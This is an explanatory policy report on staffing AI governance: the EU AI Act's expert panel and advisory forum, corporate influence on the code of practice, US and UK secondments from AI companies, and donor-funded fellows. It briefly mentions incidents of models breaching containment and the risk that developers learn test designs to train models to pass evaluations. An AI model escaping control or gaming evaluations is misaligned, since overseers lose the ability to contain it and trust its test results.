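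For each task, the Commission may appoint a lead author, called a rapporteur, and two contributors. Only these three earn a fee, and only if the AI Office requested the work. The other experts can claim travel and sometimes living expenses, but are not paid for attending meetings or commenting on papers. Neither the regulation nor the call gives a rate. The regulation refers to the EU's general financial rules, under which the Commission pays outside experts a fixed amount that it announces in advance.

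Each task pays at most three of the panel's 60 members, and the AI Office decides which tasks qualify. Members can claim a fee for a test that the office has ordered, but not for a warning that the panel itself decided to prepare. This gives members with little spare time a reason to prefer the office's agenda to their own. The pressure is modest, since most members have salaries, but it discourages the panel from using its most important power, which is to issue warnings.

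That power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model. The panel may issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the legal test for "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for the developer. An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes on a full panel. It allows the Commission to demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and request changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The AI Office has two weeks to handle a complete alert and may close it without acting.

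A rapporteur backed by a third of the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company. The AI Office may refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If the office agrees, only the rapporteur and contributors see what the company sends. The panel can make the office consider a problem, but it has no direct power over companies.

### The panel's members and first months

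The call closed in September 2025, and the panel was appointed on 1 June 2026, two months before the Commission could start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. All 60 seats went to named individuals, 49 of whom are nationals of the EU, Iceland or Norway, one more than the minimum. According to the European Commission, most panel members work in universities, and the others work in public-sector bodies, independent research or civil society. The Commission has published their declarations of interests. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës.

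On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked both companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. At the panel's regular meeting on 23 November, members were still deciding the scope of their first work on cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The Commission reported no qualified alerts or formal opinions in that account.

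The October questions are a small but real sign of the experts' influence. The companies had to answer to a regulator that had taken advice from people the companies don't employ. The experts have published too little of their advice so far to judge whether their other ties affect it.

### The advisory forum

The AI Act puts organised interests in a separate body, the advisory forum. The forum advises the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, and its members openly represent companies, associations and causes. They resemble the representative members of American advisory committees, while the panel's experts are closer to special government employees.

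The AI Act requires the advisory forum's members to be a balanced selection from industry, start-ups, smaller companies, civil society and academia, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum*. The selection must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and small and large businesses within the commercial group, but the Act sets no numbers for each group. It also sets no fee for members, so their organisations have to pay for their time.

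The European Commission chose 174 members for the AI Act Advisory Forum from more than 700 applications. Five EU agencies and standards bodies, including the Fundamental Rights Agency, hold permanent seats. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), ECNL counted 36 members from organisations registered as non-profits, or 21%, and argued that this left public-interest groups with only a fifth of the seats. ECNL is a civil society organisation with its own seat on the forum, so it has an interest in that argument. Its figure is also a rough measure of balance, because it leaves out universities that are not registered as non-profits and may include trade associations that are.

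ECNL's complaint about timing is stronger. The selection took nine months after applications closed, so the forum did not exist when the Commission was consulting on guidelines about banned and high-risk uses, or when the EU was amending the Act in early 2026. Individual companies could still lobby during that time, but small organisations had more to lose from not having a formal channel.

In November 2026 the forum elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. One is from the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office and represents non-commercial views, while the other is an executive at the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata and represents commercial views. This gives the two sides equal representation among the co-chairs, regardless of how many seats each holds. The forum also adopted its rules of procedure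 and discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice.

### Volunteers and contractors behind the code of practice

Before either body existed, the Commission needed a voluntary code of practice to explain how developers of general-purpose models could comply with the Act. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting from September 2024. The five working group chairs were Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert, Matthias Samwald, Marietje Schaake and Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. The other eight experts were vice-chairs.

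The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited academics and other independent experts to "volunteer" for these posts. It listed weekly commitments and "intensive working periods", and its description of the role promised logistical help but did not promise a fee. Even one day a week until the code appeared in July 2025 would have added up to about 40 days. A freelancer earning $800 a day, as in the earlier example, would have given up about $32,000.

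The logistical help came from a paid consortium of two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that the campaign group carried out with the German organisation LobbyControl, found that all three had ties to companies that the code would cover:

- Microsoft had selected Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award in late 2024, while Wavestone was working for the AI Office.
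- Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024.
- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, which pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

Insiders told the campaigners that the consortium handled communications, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments before they reached the drafters. Summarising gave the contractors some influence over which arguments the chairs noticed. The campaigners gave no example of a slanted summary, and Wavestone would not describe its tasks. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be politically problematic. He wanted to know whether the contractors had declared them and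 whether the Commission had checked.

In June 2025, the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Kroet (2025) noted in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the tender had barred conflicting interests that might harm the work. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the campaigners said the Commission had not answered their concerns.

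### What access the companies had

The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part in the process, and all of them could comment on drafts. But companies that develop general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs. The reported invitation list included fifteen American companies, nearly half the total. Other participants attended large online meetings where, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, they submitted questions in advance, voted for one another's questions and could not unmute themselves. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft.

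The Commission rejected the criticism, and its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The AI Office's call contradicts the claim about channels, because it announced the developers' workshops before drafting began. The office justified the workshops by calling developers the "main addressees" of the code. This is a sensible reason to consult developers closely, since they know how they test their models and the code would achieve little if none of them signed. As a safeguard, the office had promised to send minutes to everyone else, but participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that the minutes never arrived.

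Access may have become more unequal towards the end of drafting. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* alleged that a few leading American companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text.

### How the code changed between drafts

Corporate Europe Observatory compared the second draft with the third, which appeared in March 2025, and found several changes that companies had wanted.

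| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | A risk "for potential consideration" |
| Training data from third parties | Carry out copyright due diligence | Make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information |
| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibit infringing uses of the model | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk |

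Google and Microsoft had asked for the change on discrimination in identical words, in confidential papers sent to member states. This is good evidence that the two companies coordinated and that the drafters moved toward their position, but weaker evidence that the papers caused the change. The drafters had their own reason for it, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*. They thought that businesses that build products on a model should be responsible for rights violations in those products, because the model's developer cannot foresee every use. The American government was also pressing the Commission to weaken the code.

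The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also included changes that companies had not asked for. The chairs dropped numerical performance indicators but said they had sharpened the commitments on reporting. The draft contained two commitments for all developers and another 16 for those whose models pose systemic risk.

The final code, published on 10 July 2025, partly reversed the change on discrimination. Fundamental rights stayed off the list of risks that every developer of the most capable models must assess, but these developers must also identify other risks that could be systemic. In the IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that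 model providers had "obtained important concessions". OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while Meta refused.

The companies' strongest leverage was probably their freedom not to sign the code, which they would have had even if no drafter or contractor had ties to them. The chairs learned in the workshops what would make companies refuse. If they wanted a code that anyone would use, they had to take that seriously, and being paid would not have changed this.

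### What a fee can and cannot buy

Paying the chairs might have allowed freelancers to compete for the role, and it might have given the chairs more time to read comments themselves instead of relying on a contractor's summaries. The Commission paid consultancies with commercial ties to model developers to summarize the comments. Part of that contract's budget could have paid for the chairs' time or for assistants who answered only to them.

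Payment should similarly help the scientific panel with long technical tasks. Professors may have to drop teaching or other research to design a new test for dangerous capabilities, and payment makes that easier. How much payment widens the pool of experts depends on the rate, which the published rules don't set.

Selection mattered more than pay, as it did with the American councils. The ethics group's members and the code's chairs were all volunteers, but the Commission invited companies into the group, while the AI Office selected the chairs for independence and got mostly academics. Four of the thirteen chairs later joined the paid scientific panel, so introducing fees did not bring in an entirely new set of people.

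The Commission's AI envoy is unpaid, but his appointment still raised concerns about conflicts of interest. In 2026 the Commission gave the role to Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of the German engineering company Siemens. He agreed to suspend his seats on the advisory boards of Google Cloud and the AI company C3.ai, and the Commission saw no conflict in his Siemens role, according to *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Euronews, 2026). Some members of the European Parliament disagreed, partly because, they said, Siemens had tried to weaken the AI Act. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the appointment on 10 September (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, 2026). Paying him a salary would not have resolved these concerns, but the panel's ban on ties to AI providers would probably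 have ruled him out, because Siemens sells AI products.

Research ties to companies are harder to remove than company jobs. A computer science department may take a company's money for a laboratory, a doctoral student or computing time, which gives its professors a tie to the company even if they have no personal contract with it. The panel's declaration form requires experts to disclose such support. Banning it would exclude many of the people who understand the newest models. An advisory fee could not replace the support either. Ten days at, say, €500 a day would pay an expert €5,000, while a single doctoral student can cost a department well over €100,000. Governments that want more AI specialists without company support would have to fund the research years before they need the advice.

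## Company staff on loan to government

A government with too few AI specialists can borrow some from companies. A person on secondment works for government temporarily but remains another organisation's employee. Unlike council members, who come in for meetings, a secondee works in a department every day and may see its files, plans and unfinished drafts. The United States has made such loans easier since 2025, and British departments encourage them. The European Commission's rules do not allow ordinary companies to lend it staff in this way.

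### How a loan changes incentives

Suppose an AI company lends an engineer to a ministry for a year to help write its rules for buying AI systems. Either the company or the ministry may have chosen her. If the company nominates candidates, it can offer people who share its view of what government should buy, though it may simply offer good engineers who want a change. If the ministry advertises the post, the company can only decide whether to grant leave.

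If a company keeps paying an employee while she is on loan to a ministry, the ministry gets cheap labour, but the company, which wants the ministry's business, still decides her pay rises. The company has less influence over her if the government pays her salary. The ministry normally directs her daily work whoever pays her, but she would in effect have two bosses if a manager at the company also wrote her appraisal or asked for progress reports.

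Shares are harder to deal with than salary. Technology companies often pay staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that vest (become the employee's own) in instalments while they stay employed. *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes a typical case. A company awards units in December 2024 that vest quarterly over three years, and the employee takes unpaid leave to start a 12-month government job in January 2026.

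If the award was worth $240,000, the engineer would receive $80,000 of shares before she left, $80,000 during her government year and $80,000 after her return. By taking leave instead of resigning, she would keep the last $160,000. If the ministry paid her $170,000, her income for the year would be $250,000, about a third of it in shares whose value depends on how the company does.

Company staff on loan to government expect to return to their old colleagues, so they have a reason not to annoy them, even if nobody at the company ever asks for a favour. Someone who has resigned from the company is freer in this respect, although they may be looking for their next job.

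### The US Tech Force

The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, launched the US Tech Force in December 2025. The program aimed to bring in about 1,000 technologists a year, each serving one or two years. Most are early-career recruits whom agencies hire directly. The staff on loan are experienced engineering managers, mainly from partner companies.

Roughly thirty companies signed up as early Tech Force partners, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. They included the AI developers OpenAI, Meta and xAI, the chip designer Nvidia, and software and cloud companies such as Microsoft, Palantir and Oracle. Nine more, including Cisco and Scale AI, brought the total to 37 in June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. Partners can offer training and mentors, nominate employees, and promise to consider former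 Tech Force members for jobs.

OPM recruits and assesses the candidates, but individual agencies hire them, pay them and set their projects. The teams report to the head of the agency or a delegate. A partner company can therefore influence who applies, but it doesn't pay the government salary or direct the work. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) reported that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said at the launch that the managers would "effectively take a leave of absence" and would not have to sell their shares. They could return to their old jobs afterwards.

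Keeping the shares raised a legal problem, because a criminal statute bars federal employees from taking outside pay for their government work. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in March 2026 that shares awarded earlier may generally keep vesting, since they reward past work and would vest the same way during any other leave. It weighed six factors, including the company's dealings with the agency, the employee's power to influence government on the company's behalf, and whether employees on other kinds of leave get the same benefit.

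The opinion also sets some limits. A new award during the government job could be illegal pay, and companies should make any discretionary awards before they decide whom to nominate. Benefits such as health insurance should be no better for people who go into government than for those who take leave for comparable reasons. If a company has unusually strong ties to one agency, placing its employee elsewhere may be wise, but the lawyers did not think the law required this.

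OPM asked the lawyers to assume that the company is large and publicly traded, and that the employee works on "discrete technology projects" outside policymaking and withdraws from any matter that affects the company. Much of their reasoning depends on these assumptions. The lawyers did not examine start-up shares, so the opinion gave less guidance to staff at OpenAI, which was still privately held.

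The Pentagon's recruiting shows how easily technical work can move towards policy. Its "War Force" operates under the Tech Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent*). The announcement offered young recruits access to "policymaking and national-scale impact" (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). That offer was not aimed at managers on loan, so it does not contradict the lawyers' opinion, but a loaned manager who led such a team would be closer to policy than they assumed.

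Few loans have been reported so far. OPM was seeking more than 100 managers in March 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). In June, FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry* (2026) reported that the first manager had only recently started, at OPM itself, and described the planned number as small. By 17 November, about 500 engineers had started work across the whole programme, half the goal for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

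### American exchanges on company pay

Other American schemes let a company keep paying an employee it lends to an agency. One is *5 USC 3704*, part of a 2002 law on exchanges of information technology staff. Under it, the employee counts as a federal employee for the main conflict-of-interest laws, and the company may not recover the cost through its federal contracts. The intelligence agencies have a similar scheme with tighter limits. According to PolicyRisk, their borrowed staff may not access a company's trade secrets, and may do work reserved for government only if the agency's head requests it in writing.

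Congress has authorised only a few such schemes. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges* argues that this gives agencies little practical opportunity to share staff with companies. Universities and many non-profits can lend people under a separate law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

The Pentagon's exchange requires the company's agreement and the employee's consent. Until recently, returning employees also faced restrictions on contacting the office they had left, but Congress's defence act for the 2026 fiscal year lifted these for exchange participants. The Department of War's *PPTE Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the example of an engineer from a private contractor who, under the old rule, could not communicate with the former office for one to two years, but can now do so "immediately and freely".

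The Department of War argues that the old restriction led many experts to decline to take part. It presents the returning engineer's "invaluable insights and relationships" as a benefit to both the company and the department. Critics of secondment object to this benefit, since a competitor that never lent anyone would lack those relationships when the next contract came up.

OPM also wants federal staff to spend time in companies. Kevin Hennecken, who leads the Tech Force, told FedScoop that the companies he had consulted about a NASA scheme wanted exchanges to run in both directions. The Institute for Law & AI also favours sending federal staff to companies, because the government would keep what they learned. Civil servants who spend a year at a company may also come back thinking more like its staff, which is the kind of social influence Kwak describes.

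### British and European rules

The British Civil Service encourages departments to second staff to outside organisations and take secondees from them. An inward secondee works for a department but remains employed by the outside organisation. The two sides usually agree how much of the salary the department will reimburse, so the government may pay all, some or none of it.

One current scheme brings software developers, data architects and cloud engineers into government for 6 to 12 months. Government Digital and Data tells companies in its *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2026) that each secondee will "remain your employee". Applicants must declare outside interests and state whether they earn more than £97,000. The UK government's *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service* defines a conflict of interest broadly, as circumstances that create a risk that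 a secondary interest could impair or influence someone's judgement. A secondee's tie to their employer seems to meet that definition from the first day, so the department has to manage the conflict, not just check for one.

Conflicts of interest need particular care in buying decisions. In 2021 the Cabinet Office added guidance on conflicts that arise when departments recruit or borrow people from private firms, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. Some British bodies, like the Pentagon, advertise the benefits to firms of lending staff. In its *Secondment Programme*, UKGI, which manages the government's stakes in companies, promises firms that their staff will return with new knowledge and "a broader network".

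Companies can also fund government AI teams without lending them staff. In July 2025 the British government announced a fellowship for AI specialists who would spend a year building open-source tools for public services. Meta paid for it through a $1 million grant to the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI research body. Unlike staff on loan, the fellows had no jobs at Meta to return to. But Meta was promoting its own open model, Llama, so it stood to gain if government teams got used to building on open models.

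The European Commission does not take seconded national experts from private companies. Its rules require these experts to come from public administrations or intergovernmental organisations, so that private interests do not compromise the Commission's independence. It may accept experts from other employers case by case, but only after checking that the employer belongs to the public sector or is an independent university or research organisation. The Council of the EU, where the member states' ministers meet, has a similar rule, which specifies that such a university or research organisation must not aim to distribute profits.

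An engineer at Google or Mistral therefore can't join the AI Office as a seconded national expert, but can resign and apply for a job there. A researcher at a public university can come on loan even if a company funds the laboratory, provided the Commission considers the university independent. The rule also doesn't cover contractors, and the consultancies that helped run the code of practice had commercial ties to AI companies.

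| Route | Who pays the salary | Can an AI company lend staff? | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Tech Force managers | The agency; earlier share awards go on vesting | Yes | The manager can return to the company |
| Pentagon exchange | Usually the company | Yes | The employee returns and may contact the old office at once |
| British inward secondment | The employer, often with repayment by the department | Yes | The employee returns to the company |
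| EU seconded national experts | The home employer, with allowances from the Commission | No | The expert returns to a public body, university or research organisation |
| Ordinary hiring | The government | Does not apply | The person needs a new job and may face limits on which ones to take |

### Hiring from AI companies

AISI built its senior technical team mainly by hiring. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI, and Christopher Summerfield, a research director, had worked at Google DeepMind while a professor at Oxford. In 2024 and 2025, AISI advertised salaries of about £65,000 to £145,000 for researchers and engineers. Roughly half of that was an allowance for technical talent on top of normal civil service pay. An experienced researcher at a leading AI company can earn several times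 the top of that range once shares are included.

The American institute also recruited people with company experience. In 2024 it appointed Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI until 2021, as head of AI safety. The standard federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, so moving from an AI company to government can mean a large pay cut, in addition to any loss of shares.

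Some staff later move to industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, came from the White House and joined Anthropic after leaving the institute in 2025. Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic, then at AISI on methods for controlling AI systems that may be unsafe, and then at OpenAI. Such moves are common in a field this small, and neither is evidence that the person favoured a future employer while in government. But institute staff may reasonably think their next job could be at a company whose models they test.

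A past job can also count against a candidate. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the American institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department changed its mind while he was still completing the entry process. The Washington Post, excerpted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), reported that Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration.

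Burns had already left the company, so the worry was about loyalty more broadly, rather than pay. Governments would lose many of the people who know how to test advanced models if they ruled out everyone with such a past. If they rule out only people from companies that are out of favour, they are using ethics as a pretext for selecting people on political grounds.

Chris Fall, who got the post instead, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the head of CAISI's parent agency became acting director and that officials gave no details of the circumstances. Fall's departure is therefore not evidence for or against company influence.

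### Evidence that a loan changed something

When lawyers criticised the Tech Force in Nextgov/FCW in March 2026, the borrowed managers had not yet arrived, so the lawyers were describing risks. FedScoop later reported how many people had started work, but its figures do not show whether any borrowed manager influenced a draft, a choice of test or a contract.

Staff loans are better documented in British tax policy. In 2013 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the large accountancy firms for lending staff to the Treasury to advise on tax law and then selling advice on the same law. Its main example was KPMG, whose staff had advised on measures including a tax break for income from patents. The firm then highlighted their role in its marketing material. KPMG replied that its staff had given technical help and had not made policy.

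The marketing is good evidence that the firm gained commercially from the loan, but much weaker evidence that the secondees biased the law. This is because ministers already wanted the tax break, and the Treasury needed people who understood how companies would apply it. To show bias, an investigator would need to know who worked on which clause and what the text said before the secondees arrived.

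Governments don't always release even basic details about secondees. In response to a 2017 freedom of information request, the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office disclosed that five inward secondees had finished their postings since January 2016. It withheld further details because they might identify individuals. A department could withhold a junior secondee's name and still publish the lender, the dates and the subject of the work.

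### Whether to borrow, hire or train

The most practical argument for loans is that some knowledge exists mainly inside companies. An engineer who has trained a large model knows which records the developer keeps, which tests the developer could prepare for and how long a proper evaluation takes. Kupor (2026) adds in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* that nearly everyone he would want to recruit from the private sector has deferred pay, such as unvested shares, and that making them give it up would be unworkable. He also told Fortune (2026) that half of federal workers are within ten years of retirement age.

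The government is partly responsible for the shortage, however. Nextgov/FCW reported that the administration pushed more than 20,000 technologists out of federal jobs in 2025. Cynthia Brown, an ethics lawyer at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, asked why it was replacing them with people "who may still be beholden to an outside employer". AISI's allowance shows that governments can relax pay limits for specialists if they choose to. Loans make most sense for skills that a department needs briefly or has not yet had time to develop. Each secondee should train a permanent official to take over.

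Recusal is the main safeguard against divided loyalty, but it works much better for some jobs than for others. It is far easier for an engineer rebuilding a benefits database than for one writing a ministry's buying rules. The engineer writing the rules can easily stay out of the decision on her own company's bid, but a rule about security certificates or data storage could decide which companies are able to bid. If she must withdraw from everything that affects her employer, as OPM told the Justice Department its recruits would, she can't do the job the ministry borrowed her for. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told Nextgov/FCW that he would have refused to let someone advise on AI while holding AI stock.

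Confidentiality agreements and limits on later contact are meant to stop secondees from taking inside knowledge back to their employers. Preventing this is especially hard for safety institutes because they test unreleased models from competing companies. A secondee from one developer could learn about a rival's weaknesses. They could also learn how the institute designs its tests, which would help the developer train a model to pass them. A ban on seeing trade secrets, like the one in the intelligence agencies' scheme, would protect the rival but leave the secondee little useful testing to do. An institute does better to hire its testers outright. They may still leave for a company later, but they have no employer to return to and no shares vesting in a company whose models they test.

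## Fellows in government paid by foundations

Some technical specialists also work in or near government on philanthropic fellowships, usually for a year or two, while a foundation or a charity it funds pays their salaries. Most fellows have no company job to return to and no shares vesting, so the main objection to borrowing staff from AI companies doesn't apply to them. But a foundation may have strong views on AI policy, and its founder may own a great deal of technology stock. Two American programmes have drawn most of the criticism. One involved Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the other relies on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In both cases there is good evidence that donors influenced which subjects got extra staff, but very little that they influenced what those staff wrote.

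### How a charity lends someone to an agency

The usual legal route into a US agency is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* lists the organisations that may lend staff: state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres and "other eligible organizations". Under the text of the law on GovInfo, a non-profit can be eligible if one of its principal functions is to offer advice, research, education or similar services to governments or universities. Ordinary companies can't lend staff this way. The agency checks the non-profit's founding papers and tax status, and other agencies may then rely on its certification.

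The person must already have worked for the lender for at least 90 days in a career position. The agency, the lender and the employee then sign an agreement that covers the goals of the assignment, who supervises it and who pays. The assignment can last up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost. OPM advises that whichever side benefits more should pay the larger share, unless it can't afford to. Taken literally, this implies that when a charity pays a fellow's full cost, either the charity benefits more from the fellow's work than the agency does, or the agency can't afford its share.

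Borrowed fellows remain the charity's employees, but most federal ethics law applies to them. Cusick (2006), then director of the Office of Government Ethics, explained the rules to agency lawyers in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary*. The conflict-of-interest statute that covers special government employees also covers fellows, and it applies to the lender's financial interests as well as their own. Other statutes bar fellows from representing anyone else before the government and limit some of their contacts with it after they leave. The ban on outside pay for government work, which complicated the Tech Force managers' shares, does not prevent the lender from paying a fellow's salary. The Act expressly allows this, and Justice Department lawyers had informally advised that the ban does not override the Act.

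These rules apply to the organization that lends a fellow to the government, but they do little to cover that organization's funders. Suppose a charity employs a fellow with money from an investor who owns part of an AI company. The fellow is barred from helping decide whether the charity gets a federal grant. But the conflict statute doesn't treat the investor's shares as the fellow's own interest, so it wouldn't stop the fellow from working on a contract that the AI company wants. The agency's ethics lawyers could still object that the arrangement looks bad, but only if they knew about the investor.

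GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), an audit of four agencies, found that about 520 people began these assignments between fiscal years 2016 and 2020. They were always less than 1% of each agency's civilian workforce. The agencies mostly found them through existing contacts rather than advertisements. OPM lacked complete figures for the whole government and disagreed with GAO's recommendation to set up a process for collecting them.

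### Congress has its own rules

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes fellows in Congress as working under the same Act. However, the Act's definition of a federal agency includes bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office but not the offices of individual members. Fellows in those offices must follow House or Senate ethics rules.

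The House banned private funding of its official work in 1977, and a House ethics committee soon applied the ban to donated services because it saw no logical difference between free labour and money. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowship programmes that mainly benefit the participant's education and give no undue advantage to special interests. Members can choose their own fellows but may not raise money for the programme that sends them.

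The Senate has a similar educational test, which the supervising senator applies. Under the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, a supervisor must also report anyone who works in an office for more than four weeks while paid by an outside source. The House kept no records of its fellows, according to Stretton's *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, submitted to a House committee for the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

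| Where the fellow works | What the fellow should avoid | What the office records |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Particular matters affecting the fellow's own finances or the lender's | A written agreement; some fellows also file a financial disclosure |
| Senate | Issues related to the interests of the company or industry that pays | A supervisor's report on hiring, every quarter and at the end, according to the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021) |
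| House | Duties that directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor | Nothing, when Stretton testified |

Compliance with the Senate's disclosure rules for fellows has been poor. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* found that about 14% of 442 reports filed between April 2016 and July 2018 did not state who paid the fellow. It also found that only 42% of the Senate fellows listed from 2008 to 2018 by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which places scientists in Congress, had filed at least one of the two required forms. Even a correct form may not reveal much, because it must name the organisation that pays the fellow but not that organisation's donors.

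Both chambers' rules are easiest to apply to commercial sponsors. A nuclear industry group clearly benefits if its fellow helps pass a law that subsidises reactors. A foundation that wants stricter AI laws earns nothing from them, so it is unclear whether a fellow who works on such a law has given the foundation a "benefit".

### Schmidt Futures and the White House science office

Schmidt's philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, was a limited liability company, so it could not lend staff to agencies itself. But it could give money to the Day One Project, a programme of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). As a non-profit, FAS could employ fellows and lend them to the government.

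In March 2022, Politico reported that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salaries of two employees of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. More than a dozen of the office's staff had been associates of Eric Schmidt, according to the summary in *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden's Science and Technology Office* (Becker's Hospital Review). That December, Politico reported that Schmidt had helped fund the salaries of more than two dozen Biden administration officials through the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

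The best-documented case is Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. In August 2021 Elaine Ho, who handled staffing at the science office, wrote in an email that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for him. She said he would join as a Day One fellow and that she had already contacted FAS. According to Senator Grassley's office (2023), the fellowship lasted six weeks and ended when Aidinoff became the science office's acting chief of staff.

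Schmidt, who had chaired a national commission on AI, had a financial stake in the office's field. His investments included Rebellion Defense, which sells AI to the military, and the AI companies Abacus.AI and SandboxAQ. Winters (2022) listed these holdings in *Playing Both Sides*, written for the privacy group EPIC, and added that two more officials in the science office worked part-time at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre whose board Schmidt chaired.

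Rachel Wallace, the office's former general counsel, told Politico that its lawyers had become increasingly concerned about how much influence Schmidt Futures could gain through staff with financial ties to it. Wallace was on bad terms with the office's leaders, and her complaint about the director, Eric Lander, had contributed to his resignation that February. But Ho's email supports what she said about outside funding. The lawyers had some success, urging one staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded, according to Winters.

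Schmidt replied that he had met every requirement and only wanted to help the country with its "shortcomings" in technology. According to InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group, Schmidt Futures and FAS said that no donor supplied more than 30% of the project's funding. If FAS pooled its donations, at most 30 cents of every dollar paid to a fellow came from Schmidt. But officials didn't always think of the money as pooled. In the email, Ho treated Aidinoff's post as Schmidt's to fund, and a conference programme listed a fellow at the Department of Education as a "Schmidt Impact Fellow".

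In January 2023 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, asked the science office for a list of its borrowed staff, for their agreements, and for its communications with FAS and Schmidt Futures. His letter relies on Politico for its facts, so it doesn't independently confirm them. It also doesn't identify any policy that a fellow changed.

In one case, Ho's email shows that the administration had settled on Aidinoff, who already had ties to the president, and then looked for someone to pay him. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Schmidt planted him. But OPM tells agencies not to use these assignments to get around limits on staff numbers, and a small office comes close to doing that when it asks a donor to pay for its chosen adviser. An office that expects to ask again also has a reason to stay on good terms with the donor. Neither the emails nor Grassley's letter shows whether that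 affected any advice.

### How Horizon chooses and pays its fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in AI and biotechnology in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Its co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, had worked briefly as a contractor for OpenAI and then at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. He found there that people who understood the technology but had no policy experience were risky to hire, and that few programmes trained them.

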